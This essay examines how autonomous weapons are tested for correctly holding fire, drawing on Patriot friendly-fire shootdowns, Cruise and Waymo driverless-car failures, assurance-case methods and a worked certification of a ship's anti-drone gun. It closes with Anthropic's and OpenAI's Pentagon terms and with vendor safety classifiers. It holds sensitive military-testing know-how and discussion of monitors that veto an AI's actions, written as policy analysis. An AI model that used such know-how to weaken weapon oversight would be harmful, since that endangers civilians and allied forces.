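After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had led a review of the shootdowns, describes how this safeguard failed on April 2. A false ballistic-missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

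In this account, the launchers were already holding fire, and the officer did not realize that the order ending the hold was also an order to attack. Testers usually check that a weapon enters a waiting state when it should. They also need to check every way it can leave that state, including what happens when a tired officer gives an ambiguous order.

According to US Central Command's summary, as covered in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center instead each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain how a plane could pass for a much faster missile. A false track would explain it, which is a reason to prefer Hawley's version, although Hawley published it 14 years after the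 event.

If interference created the track, testers should run several radars close together and look for false targets. If the software misclassified a real jet, they should fly more friendly aircraft past the battery on unusual paths.

### What testers already knew

Before the war, a series of operational tests had already revealed the basic fault, that Patriot's software misclassified some of the objects it tracked. Hawley found this when reviewing 20 years of test reports. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the findings did not reach crew training. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix.

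The Army assumed that Patriot operators would catch the software's mistakes but never tested whether they would. Training made them less likely to do so, because crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. Nobody had tested the confusing case in which an aircraft resembled a missile, its transponder was silent, and the crew had poor communications and little practice in doubting the computer.

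As a first remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its authorization, even in self-defense, which was close to an order always to defer. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to stop. The Army later changed the software, added oversight to the firing decision and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

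These changes helped less than the Army had hoped. When it tested new software and a new command post a few years later, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. A decade after that, Hawley reported that such errors continued to occur in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Tests that follow a script closely will therefore make such a system look better than it is.

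### One war, several error rates

Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. US units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) within possible reach of 60 Patriot units. The error rate depends on whether it is calculated per engagement or per sortie.

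| What the two shootdowns are divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US units | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| 2.46 million pairings of a sortie with a Patriot unit | 1 in 1.23 million |
| Friendly aircraft that resembled a missile and gave no IFF reply | unknown |

The first row gives Patriot's selective risk, but there were so few engagements that the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The last row comes closest to a missed-deferral rate, but no published count of such aircraft exists. The system and its crews failed every time if there were two, but held fire in 99% of cases if there were 200.

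The ratio of friendly flights to missiles also explains how a system with a low error rate per flight could have such a high share of wrongful shots. Suppose Patriot fires at one friendly flight in 20,500 and at every enemy missile. In a war with as many missiles as friendly flights, about one shot in 20,500 would be wrong. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, two of the 11 shots would be wrong. The panel judged that a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

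### How far driverless cars resemble weapons

Newer military records are sparse, so testers can learn from driverless taxis if they account for the differences. Unlike a missile, a taxi can usually stop and wait. It drives on mapped streets, with traffic rules and a radio link that usually works. Few people try to fool it, and its owner has the recordings and can inspect the car the same evening. Regulators can demand documents, and passersby film mistakes. Taxis are also not built to destroy anything, so their failure rates are almost useless for estimating a drone's.

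Weapons testers can learn from how self-driving cars fail to defer properly. If a deferral goes wrong on a mapped street with no enemy present, testers should check for the same fault in a weapon.

### When the fallback does the harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too. Carrier Management (2024) summarizes the engineering firm Exponent's findings on what happened next. The car could have stopped where it was, but its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and carried out a fallback action, pulling over to the curb. It dragged the woman about 20 feet. The software had failed to locate her because most of her body was outside the view of the car's laser sensor.

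CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* adds that the car was already in the lane next to the curb, but a location error kept its software from registering this.

According to Cruise's recall filing, published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the car chose whether to stop or pull over after a collision based on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. The car therefore relied on its perception just after that perception had failed. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023.

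The same problem affects a drone that can circle, fly home or land in a field. If it has deferred because it can't make out what is below, its software may also be wrong about whether the field is empty. Testers should give the weapon false information as it chooses a fallback and check whether it still does something safe. A fixed fallback is easier to test than a choice of several, but no single action is safe everywhere; a car that always stops, for example, will sometimes stop on a railway crossing.

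### When a whole fleet asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that requests spiked and a backlog built up, which added to the congestion.

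A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the cars coped well at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The remote staff fell behind as the outage continued into the evening. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for firefighters and police, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. A few stalled cars blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over.

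The failure occurred because there were too few people to handle the requests from so many cars. Each request may have been sensible, and a test of one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong. The confirmation system had coped with smaller outages, so they had not exposed the weakness either.

The same could happen to drones without any enemy action. Suppose 60 drones each send two requests an hour to four operators, who each clear one a minute. The operators receive 120 requests an hour and can handle 240. If smoke then makes each drone ask eight times an hour, 240 requests will be waiting after an hour. A drone that asks at that point will wait another hour, which is longer than many small drones can stay in the air. A certificate for a weapon that defers by asking should therefore state how many weapons may share one operator, and testers should run that many at once in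 bad conditions.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which in practice means making fewer requests. That is reasonable when a traffic light fails, because treating the junction as a four-way stop is a well-understood rule. No such rule exists for a drone over a smoky valley, so cutting its requests would be much riskier than adding operators or grounding some of the drones.

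### School buses and 100 million miles

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for these buses and then drive past them. By December the company was citing more than 100 million miles of driverless travel, but most of those miles provide little evidence about this failure because the cars were running different software when they drove them.

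According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, its cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software version released on August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. This caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they might be blocking it and drive on to clear its path.

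The car deferred correctly at first, but a different rule ended the deferral too soon. A test that stopped recording once the car was stationary would have counted this as a success. A drone might likewise hold its fire on an armored harvester until a rule for using its last minutes of fuel made it attack. Engineers have to look for conflicts between deferral and the software's other functions.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, about a week after the version went into wide use. By November 17 the company had replaced the software in all 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

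Cars still passed buses after that, and at least one of these cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The software had deferred and sent the right question, but the worker's answer was wrong. Experiments on how operators respond had already given reason to expect such errors.

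Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so doing no worse than nearby drivers would have been a very low standard. The NTSB is also investigating a case from March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

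The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and roughly nine school months followed. If the count covers all of that time, most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it cut the monthly rate by three-quarters. The repair clearly did not end the incidents, though. A lack of citations is also weak evidence of success, since the first known case, in September 2025, didn't lead to one.

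In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo used a quicker remedy, restricting when and where its cars could drive while engineers repaired the software. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits because cars slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it, and it restricted freeway driving because cars could enter closed construction zones there at speed. A military could likewise restrict the conditions in which a drone operates while engineers repair its software.

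### What never enters the record

All these cases became public because something visibly went wrong. When a weapon correctly holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no investigation. Near misses are almost as easy to overlook. According to Hawley, stories circulated during the 1991 Gulf War of Patriot nearly firing on friendly aircraft, but they remained anecdotes, and the Army came away trusting the automatic mode more. The Tornado's classification depended on its path at one moment, so other aircraft may well have matched the criteria for a few seconds in 2003 without being fired on.

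Some near misses become known only because they happened alongside a more serious accident. In December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a second crew who saw another missile turn toward their jet and considered ejecting. The cruiser was not an autonomous weapon, but an autonomous weapon could have a similar near miss with nobody close enough to see it.

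First accounts can also name the wrong weapon. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets on March 1 to Kuwaiti air defenses. A day later, The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a press report, which it could not confirm, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. If that report is right, the incident may not belong on a list of air-defense failures. Neither account shows that autonomy played any part.

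Military investigations are slow and mostly secret. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 investigation, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Even as an ally, Britain had trouble with American technical data, which arrived in a format that British systems couldn't use and helped delay the Tornado inquiry, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The incident repository proposed in the Senate would help only if units reported near misses as well as crashes.

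Civilian companies disclose more, but not everything. Cruise played, or tried to play, regulators a video of its car dragging the pedestrian. When transmission problems interfered, its staff did not mention the dragging, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. A law firm's review did not establish that the staff meant to mislead regulators. After the power cut, Waymo would not tell a California regulator's conference how many cars had stalled, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

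The public record on school buses has the same gap. Austin's schools have counted 19 violations and Atlanta's six, but the public documents don't give the number of stopped buses that the cars met. Austin's count would mean a failure rate of 1.9% if the cars met 1,000 stopped buses there, and about 0.1% if they met 20,000. The two cities' counts may not be comparable either, because the bus in the January case carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without them would miss most violations. Media reports, not crash data, prompted NHTSA's first inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

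Part of this is easy to fix for a weapon that logs what it detects. Analysts can take a random sample of the objects it assessed as possible targets, including those it rejected a second later, and compare the logs with later photographs. That would supply the missing denominator and show how often the weapon came close to a mistake.

### Failures that many systems share

Waymo's August software put the same fault in judging school buses into 3,067 cars, whereas a person who makes that mistake affects one car. In another case, a single power cut left a large part of one city's fleet needing help from the same remote staff. Reliability engineers call it common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a situation.

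Agreement between two batteries is weaker confirmation than it appears if their errors can share a cause. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, each battery's report made the other's more believable. If each of two batteries misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will misclassify the same aircraft once in a million. If a tenth of the errors come from a shared cause, such as identical classification rules, both will be wrong about once in 10,000, or 100 times as often. A second report is much stronger evidence if it comes from a different kind of sensor running different software.

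Shared faults also make a clean service record less reassuring. Suppose 100 identical drones each meet one confusing case, and each has a 1% chance of attacking wrongly. If their errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. If they all fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 1% chance of 100. The average is one wrongful attack either way, but in the second case a commander would almost certainly see no wrongful attacks before all the drones failed together.

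Identical software does make repairs faster. Waymo installed its school-bus update across the fleet in 12 days, in stages in case the new version had faults of its own. A military could also install each new version on a few drones first. But the school-bus fault took about a week to appear with thousands of cars on the road every day, so a few drones flying occasional missions might need months to expose a similar one.

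## Combining the evidence into a certificate

An official who has to approve an autonomous weapon may have live trials, simulations, red-team reports and some service records, but no formula for combining them. Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence in an assurance case. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) gives a common definition: a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that US regulators ask infusion pump makers for assurance cases, and that standards for cars, railways and radioactive waste recommend them.

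### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

An assurance case starts with a top-level claim, such as "this gun rarely fires when it should defer", and breaks it into smaller claims until a test result or a proof can support each one directly. Often the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that they should imply it wherever possible. In their example, a test campaign is sound only if the method of judging outcomes is right, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software in use. Someone must also show that nothing else could have spoiled the campaign. When that claim is written down, reviewers know where to look for a gap.

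Evidence should also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this is

[P(*e*|*c*) − P(*e*|not *c*)] / [P(*e*|*c*) + P(*e*|not *c*)],

where P(*e*|*c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(*e*|not *c*) is the chance if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a gun fires in 0.1% of confusing cases, and the alternative is that it fires in 5%. A clean record on 30 staged decoys has a 97% chance under the claim and a 21% chance under the alternative, which gives 0.64 on a scale that ends at 1. A clean record in 3,000 clear encounters is equally likely either way, so as evidence about missed deferrals it scores zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such figures in most cases and think that ratings like "low" and "high" are useful enough.

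A defeater is a reason the case might be wrong. Some defeaters weaken the link between the evidence and the claim (all 30 decoys were the same model), and others contradict the claim (a red team got the gun to fire on an allied drone). People who build a case tend to interpret everything in its favor, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that someone also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. For each defeater, engineers have to show that it is mistaken, change the weapon or the claim, or ask an official to openly accept the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, concludes that a case has failed if a significant doubt remains.

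It is harder to say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Some practitioners count defeaters, which are specific doubts about the argument, so a case with nine resolved out of ten scores 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. The tenth doubt might be about a decoy that fools the weapon every time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a way to calculate a probability for a whole argument, but they rank it below sound logic and the search for defeaters, and their framework sets no pass mark.

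Car makers and roboticists have adapted assurance cases to autonomous machines. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, prescribes what a safety case must contain but sets no acceptable accident rate. ISO 21448 covers harm that a car can do when nothing in it has broken, such as when its camera misreads a scene. Engineers using it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. One of the eight stages in the University of York's guidance, SACE, covers what a system does outside its intended context, which is close to deferral. But SACE is meant for "complex but known" settings, according to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), and a battlefield is seldom known in that sense.

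### A case for a ship's anti-drone gun

Suppose a navy wants to certify a gun that defends a frigate against small attack drones. The gun detects them by radar and camera, and in automatic mode it fires unless a sailor stops it. When it defers, it holds fire and prompts the sailor for a decision. Confusing cases include an allied drone whose transponder has failed, a survey drone from a research ship, and an attack drone with a ferry directly behind it.

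The top claim might be that in daylight, at least 20 kilometers from land, the gun and its operator together fire in no more than 2% of confusing cases, with 95% confidence. A companion claim, with its own evidence, would be that the gun defers needlessly on no more than 1% of attacking drones. The table breaks down the first claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
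| They fire in at most 1% of confusing cases of known kinds | 408 encounters at sea with ordinary crews and an unloaded gun, no wrongful decision to fire | The staged scenes were easier than real ones |
| About 2% of confusing cases are of kinds not on the testers' list | 400 recorded confusing encounters, in which eight kinds appeared once | The recordings come from peacetime |
| They fire in at most 46% of cases of new kinds | A copy of the software, trained without 20 of the known kinds, led to four wrongful decisions in 20 scenes | The 20 kinds resemble the rest more than a real surprise would |
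| Automatic mode switches off outside the approved area | A proof about the switching software, and trials with false satellite signals | The ship's position can be further off than engineers assumed |
| The tested software is the software on the ship | A digital fingerprint of the installed files | The ship's computer or cameras differ from those in the tests |

The sea trials need 408 encounters, not the usual 299, because the top claim depends on three uncertain figures. If each had 95% confidence, the chance that at least one was wrong could reach 15%. Keeping that chance to at most 5% requires about 98.3% confidence in each.

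The known kinds contribute 98% × 1%, or 0.98 percentage points, to the overall rate, and the new kinds contribute 2% × 46%, or 0.92 points, for a total of 1.9%, just inside the limit. Simulation and red-team results aren't listed as support because they are used here mainly to supply defeaters. If a search finds that low sun behind an allied drone makes the gun fire, the engineers have to repair the fault or exclude low sun from the claim.

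The weakest part of the case is the share of new kinds. The case treats 2% as a firm limit, but that figure is only an estimate from eight single sightings. The true share could easily be 3%, which would bring the total to about 2.4%, and the claim would fail. More recordings would narrow the estimate, but only for the sort of traffic recorded, and an enemy who designs a new decoy can quickly raise the share. The certificate would therefore have to exclude decoys unlike those the red team tried, or officials would have to explicitly accept that uncertainty.

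### Ways to make the claim smaller

When the evidence can't support a claim, a program can collect more evidence or narrow the claim. Programs usually choose to narrow the operating envelope. If restricting the gun to the open sea cuts the list of confusing kinds from 50 to 12, testers need 3,588 clean trials instead of 14,950 to show a 1% limit for every kind. They still have to show that the gun or its crew will detect when the ship leaves the envelope. The restriction may also rule out the gun where a ship needs it most, near a coast.

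A certificate should also state whether the gun is unable to fire near land or only has orders not to. According to Just Security, some weapons that could act alone are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. A commander can apply a written order quickly and at little cost, but can also cancel it when under attack.

Restricting the weapon to materiel targets (objects, not people) removes some of the hardest judgments, because testers no longer have to stage surrenders or decide who counts as a fighter. But people can still be inside or behind the object. The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado was being used against missiles, so a rule against targeting people would not have saved the crew. A materiel-only restriction depends on how well the software tells a drone from a light aircraft, so testers have to measure that.

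Limits on time and area are easiest to certify if engineers enforce them outside the AI. A small program can compare the clock and the ship's position with fixed limits and cut the firing circuit when either is exceeded. Because the program is short and contains no neural network, engineers can prove how it behaves for every input. *ACCESS* (2024) includes a similar example, an assurance case for an underwater vehicle with a formally verified model of its safety controller. Proving the cutoff logic replaces hundreds of trials of it, and the proof still holds whenever the classifier is retrained. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the position data, the choice of limits, or mistakes the AI makes with high confidence inside those limits.

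The same program could limit the damage from a shared fault. If each gun returns to manual control after three engagements, six ships with the same fault can make at most 18 wrongful engagements before a person has to step in.

An independent monitor is a second system that can veto a shot. Suppose the main software fails to defer in 5% of confusing cases and the monitor fails to veto in 10% of confusing cases. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.5% of cases. If the monitor also fails in every case where the main software does, both fail in 5%. Testers can't assume the 0.5% figure. To show it, they need 598 trials of the pair without a failure, the same number as for any other system with a 0.5% limit. A monitor saves more work when engineers can verify it separately, as with a simple rule that blocks any shot at an object large enough to carry a person. Monitors also add needless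 deferrals. If the main software needlessly holds fire against 1% of attackers and the monitor vetoes shots at 2%, up to 3% get past the gun.

Fielding the gun in stages leaves part of the proof until after deployment begins. At first, the gun might only record what it would have done while sailors do the shooting. It could then fire with an operator's approval, later fire by itself on the open sea, and only after that operate closer to land. This measures needless deferrals quickly because clear cases are common, but it measures missed deferrals slowly. If a fleet has 100 encounters a day and one in 10,000 is confusing, it meets one confusing case every 100 days and would take 82 years to meet 299. Every stage therefore also needs tests that deliberately create confusing cases. Good results far from land are weak evidence of how the gun will behave in crowded waters, so each expansion needs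 its own confusing scenes and its own pass mark, fixed before the stage begins.

### What to test again after an update

*Assured Autonomy* (2020) calls assurance "context-dependent and not once and for all". Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers have checked a method of judging test results against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without more knowledge of how the method works, the check is worth nothing for the new version.

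An assurance case helps because it records which claims depend on which component. If engineers retrain the gun's classifier, they have to repeat the sea trials and the test with withheld kinds, but not the proof about the switching software. The share of new kinds depends mostly on what is in the air, not on the classifier, but analysts should still check that the new software treats scenes of one kind alike, since they defined the kinds that way.

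Repeating every test after each update is expensive. A program that updated its classifier monthly would need 4,896 sea encounters a year for the first claim alone. It could instead release two updates a year, or freeze the part of the software that decides when to defer while improving the part that tracks drones. Before each release, engineers should run a differential test of the old and new versions on every stored confusing scene. This costs little and can stop a bad release, but it can't replace testing on fresh, hidden scenes.

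There may not be time to run 408 trials before installing an update that counters a new enemy decoy. A sensible emergency rule would let the ship use the new version immediately, with an operator approving each shot until the trials are complete. This would give the crew the improved tracking without extending the old certificate to untested software.

### Who should set the acceptable rate

Testers can measure the rate of missed deferrals, but they have no special authority to say what rate is acceptable. Suppose planners expect the frigate to meet 500 attacking drones and 20 confusing cases in a campaign. At the rates in the claims, it will on average make 0.4 wrongful engagements and let five attackers past the gun by deferring needlessly. If other defenses stop four of those five, one hits the ship. A more cautious setting might halve the missed deferrals and double the needless ones,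 resulting in 0.2 wrongful engagements and two hits.

The choice between those settings trades sailors' lives against those of strangers. Commanders know best how much harm a hit would do, but caution puts their own crews at risk. The program office wants its weapon to pass, and the people in the ferry have no say. These are good reasons for senior civilian officials to set both limits before the trials, with advice from commanders and lawyers, and for an independent office to take the measurements.

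Congress could check those officials without choosing the figures itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must by law tell the defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defense bill would also require the department to share details of its AI safety testing. A legal duty to disclose the limits, and the results against them, would last longer than figures written into law, which might become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months.

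### Whether testing can ever be enough

Some critics think no certificate could justify certain weapons. In its review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch calls for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on all autonomous weapons that target people. It wants the rest regulated. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly recommended in 2021 that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people, and limit others by target, place and duration.

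Their case is strongest for weapons aimed at people. Reviewers may disagree about the right answers for scenes of surrender, and nobody can list all the ways frightened people behave. The Department of Defense rules out reducing risk by never engaging targets, but Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging might be the right outcome in such cases. It also objects on moral grounds to machines killing people, which no test result would answer.

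Opponents of a ban reply that it would also block weapons that spare civilians. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". This is plausible for a weapon that hits what it aims at, but accuracy against valid targets doesn't show that a weapon defers when it should. The argument is stronger for the ship's gun, because testers can list and stage most of the cases that might confuse it. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that looser review of local defenses against materiel targets "may be legitimate".

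A related argument is that a weapon should only have to do better than people. Sailors get tired and scared, and they have shot down friendly aircraft. If a gun makes half as many wrongful shots as a crew, refusing to use it leads to more deaths. This standard is fair, but applying it requires measuring how often crews wrongly fire. Suppose they do so in 5 of 100 staged scenes. Their true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, so a cautious tester would compare the gun with 1.6%, which takes 186 trials without a wrongful shot instead of the 59 needed for a 5% limit. The gun should also be tested in the same scenes as the crews. It could have a better average because it beats them in haze, yet be fooled by every decoy, and a single fault in the gun would affect all the ships at once.

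Others think the existing review is good enough. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have an obvious interest in weapons that don't hit their own side, but that interest is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians. Gallego argues that the United States could also lose access to bases after such an incident, a risk that a program manager in a hurry may not consider.

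Outsiders also have little evidence that the review works. Human Rights Watch reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. A defense official told NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, but the directive permits weapons without one. The department has a good reason not to publish error rates, because knowing which decoys work would help an enemy. It could still show the error rates to cleared congressional staff.

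The most urgent argument against waiting for certification is that delay also kills, because a frigate that waits a year for a certified gun has weaker defenses for that year. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth has issued orders to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, and quotes a spokesperson for the task force in charge as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The argument is persuasive for a ship already under attack, and it supports early use in a narrow envelope with a sailor approving shots. It doesn't support skipping the tests for automatic mode near a busy port. Hurrying is hardest to justify for offensive weapons, because a commander can usually send something else.

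### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the Pentagon

In February 2026 the dispute reached the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defense, and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

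The statement gives no error rate and doesn't distinguish a ship's gun from a drone that hunts people, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular weapon is certifiable. Later bench tests give it some support, since even GPT-6.1 Terra answered 22% of the unanswerable questions about video when it was allowed to refuse. But the questions were about household scenes, and many weapons would use a small specialized classifier instead of a frontier model.

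The government's best reply is about who decides, and the White House memorandum of June requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. A supplier's veto in the middle of a battle could be deadly, but a warning about what a product can't do doesn't give its maker a veto. Engine makers state temperature limits, and nobody regards that as interference in military decisions. In an assurance case, Anthropic's warning would be a defeater, and program managers who wanted to use the model would have to answer it with test results.

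OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same week. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's technology may not direct autonomous weapons, and it quotes part of the contract, including two passages about weapons.

One provision bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This may prohibit very few uses, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not mean manual human control of the weapon.

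The other passage, which cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, requires the military to test AI thoroughly before deploying it in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, "to ensure" that the system works as intended in realistic conditions. Taken literally, "ensure" is stricter than the directive's "sufficient confidence". But like the directive, the passage sets no error rate, doesn't mention deferral and doesn't name anyone to judge whether the tests were good enough.

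OpenAI says the contract refers to policies as they exist today, so a weaker directive would not loosen it. The passage on testing includes a date, which supports this reading. But the passage on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer could argue that it changes whenever the policy does.

OpenAI relies mainly on a technical protection, running its models only in the cloud with safety software it controls. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, because the Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by where the software runs. A model in a data center could in principle pick targets for a gun on a ship, and OpenAI's safety software and staff would then have to catch that use.

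Cloud deployment also complicates certification because OpenAI keeps the right to update its safety classifiers, which could change how often the whole system declines a request. The White House memorandum bars suppliers from materially modifying such systems without the government's knowledge and approval. A certifier would need that rule to cover small updates too, because a change that looks minor to the supplier could alter the rate of missed deferrals.
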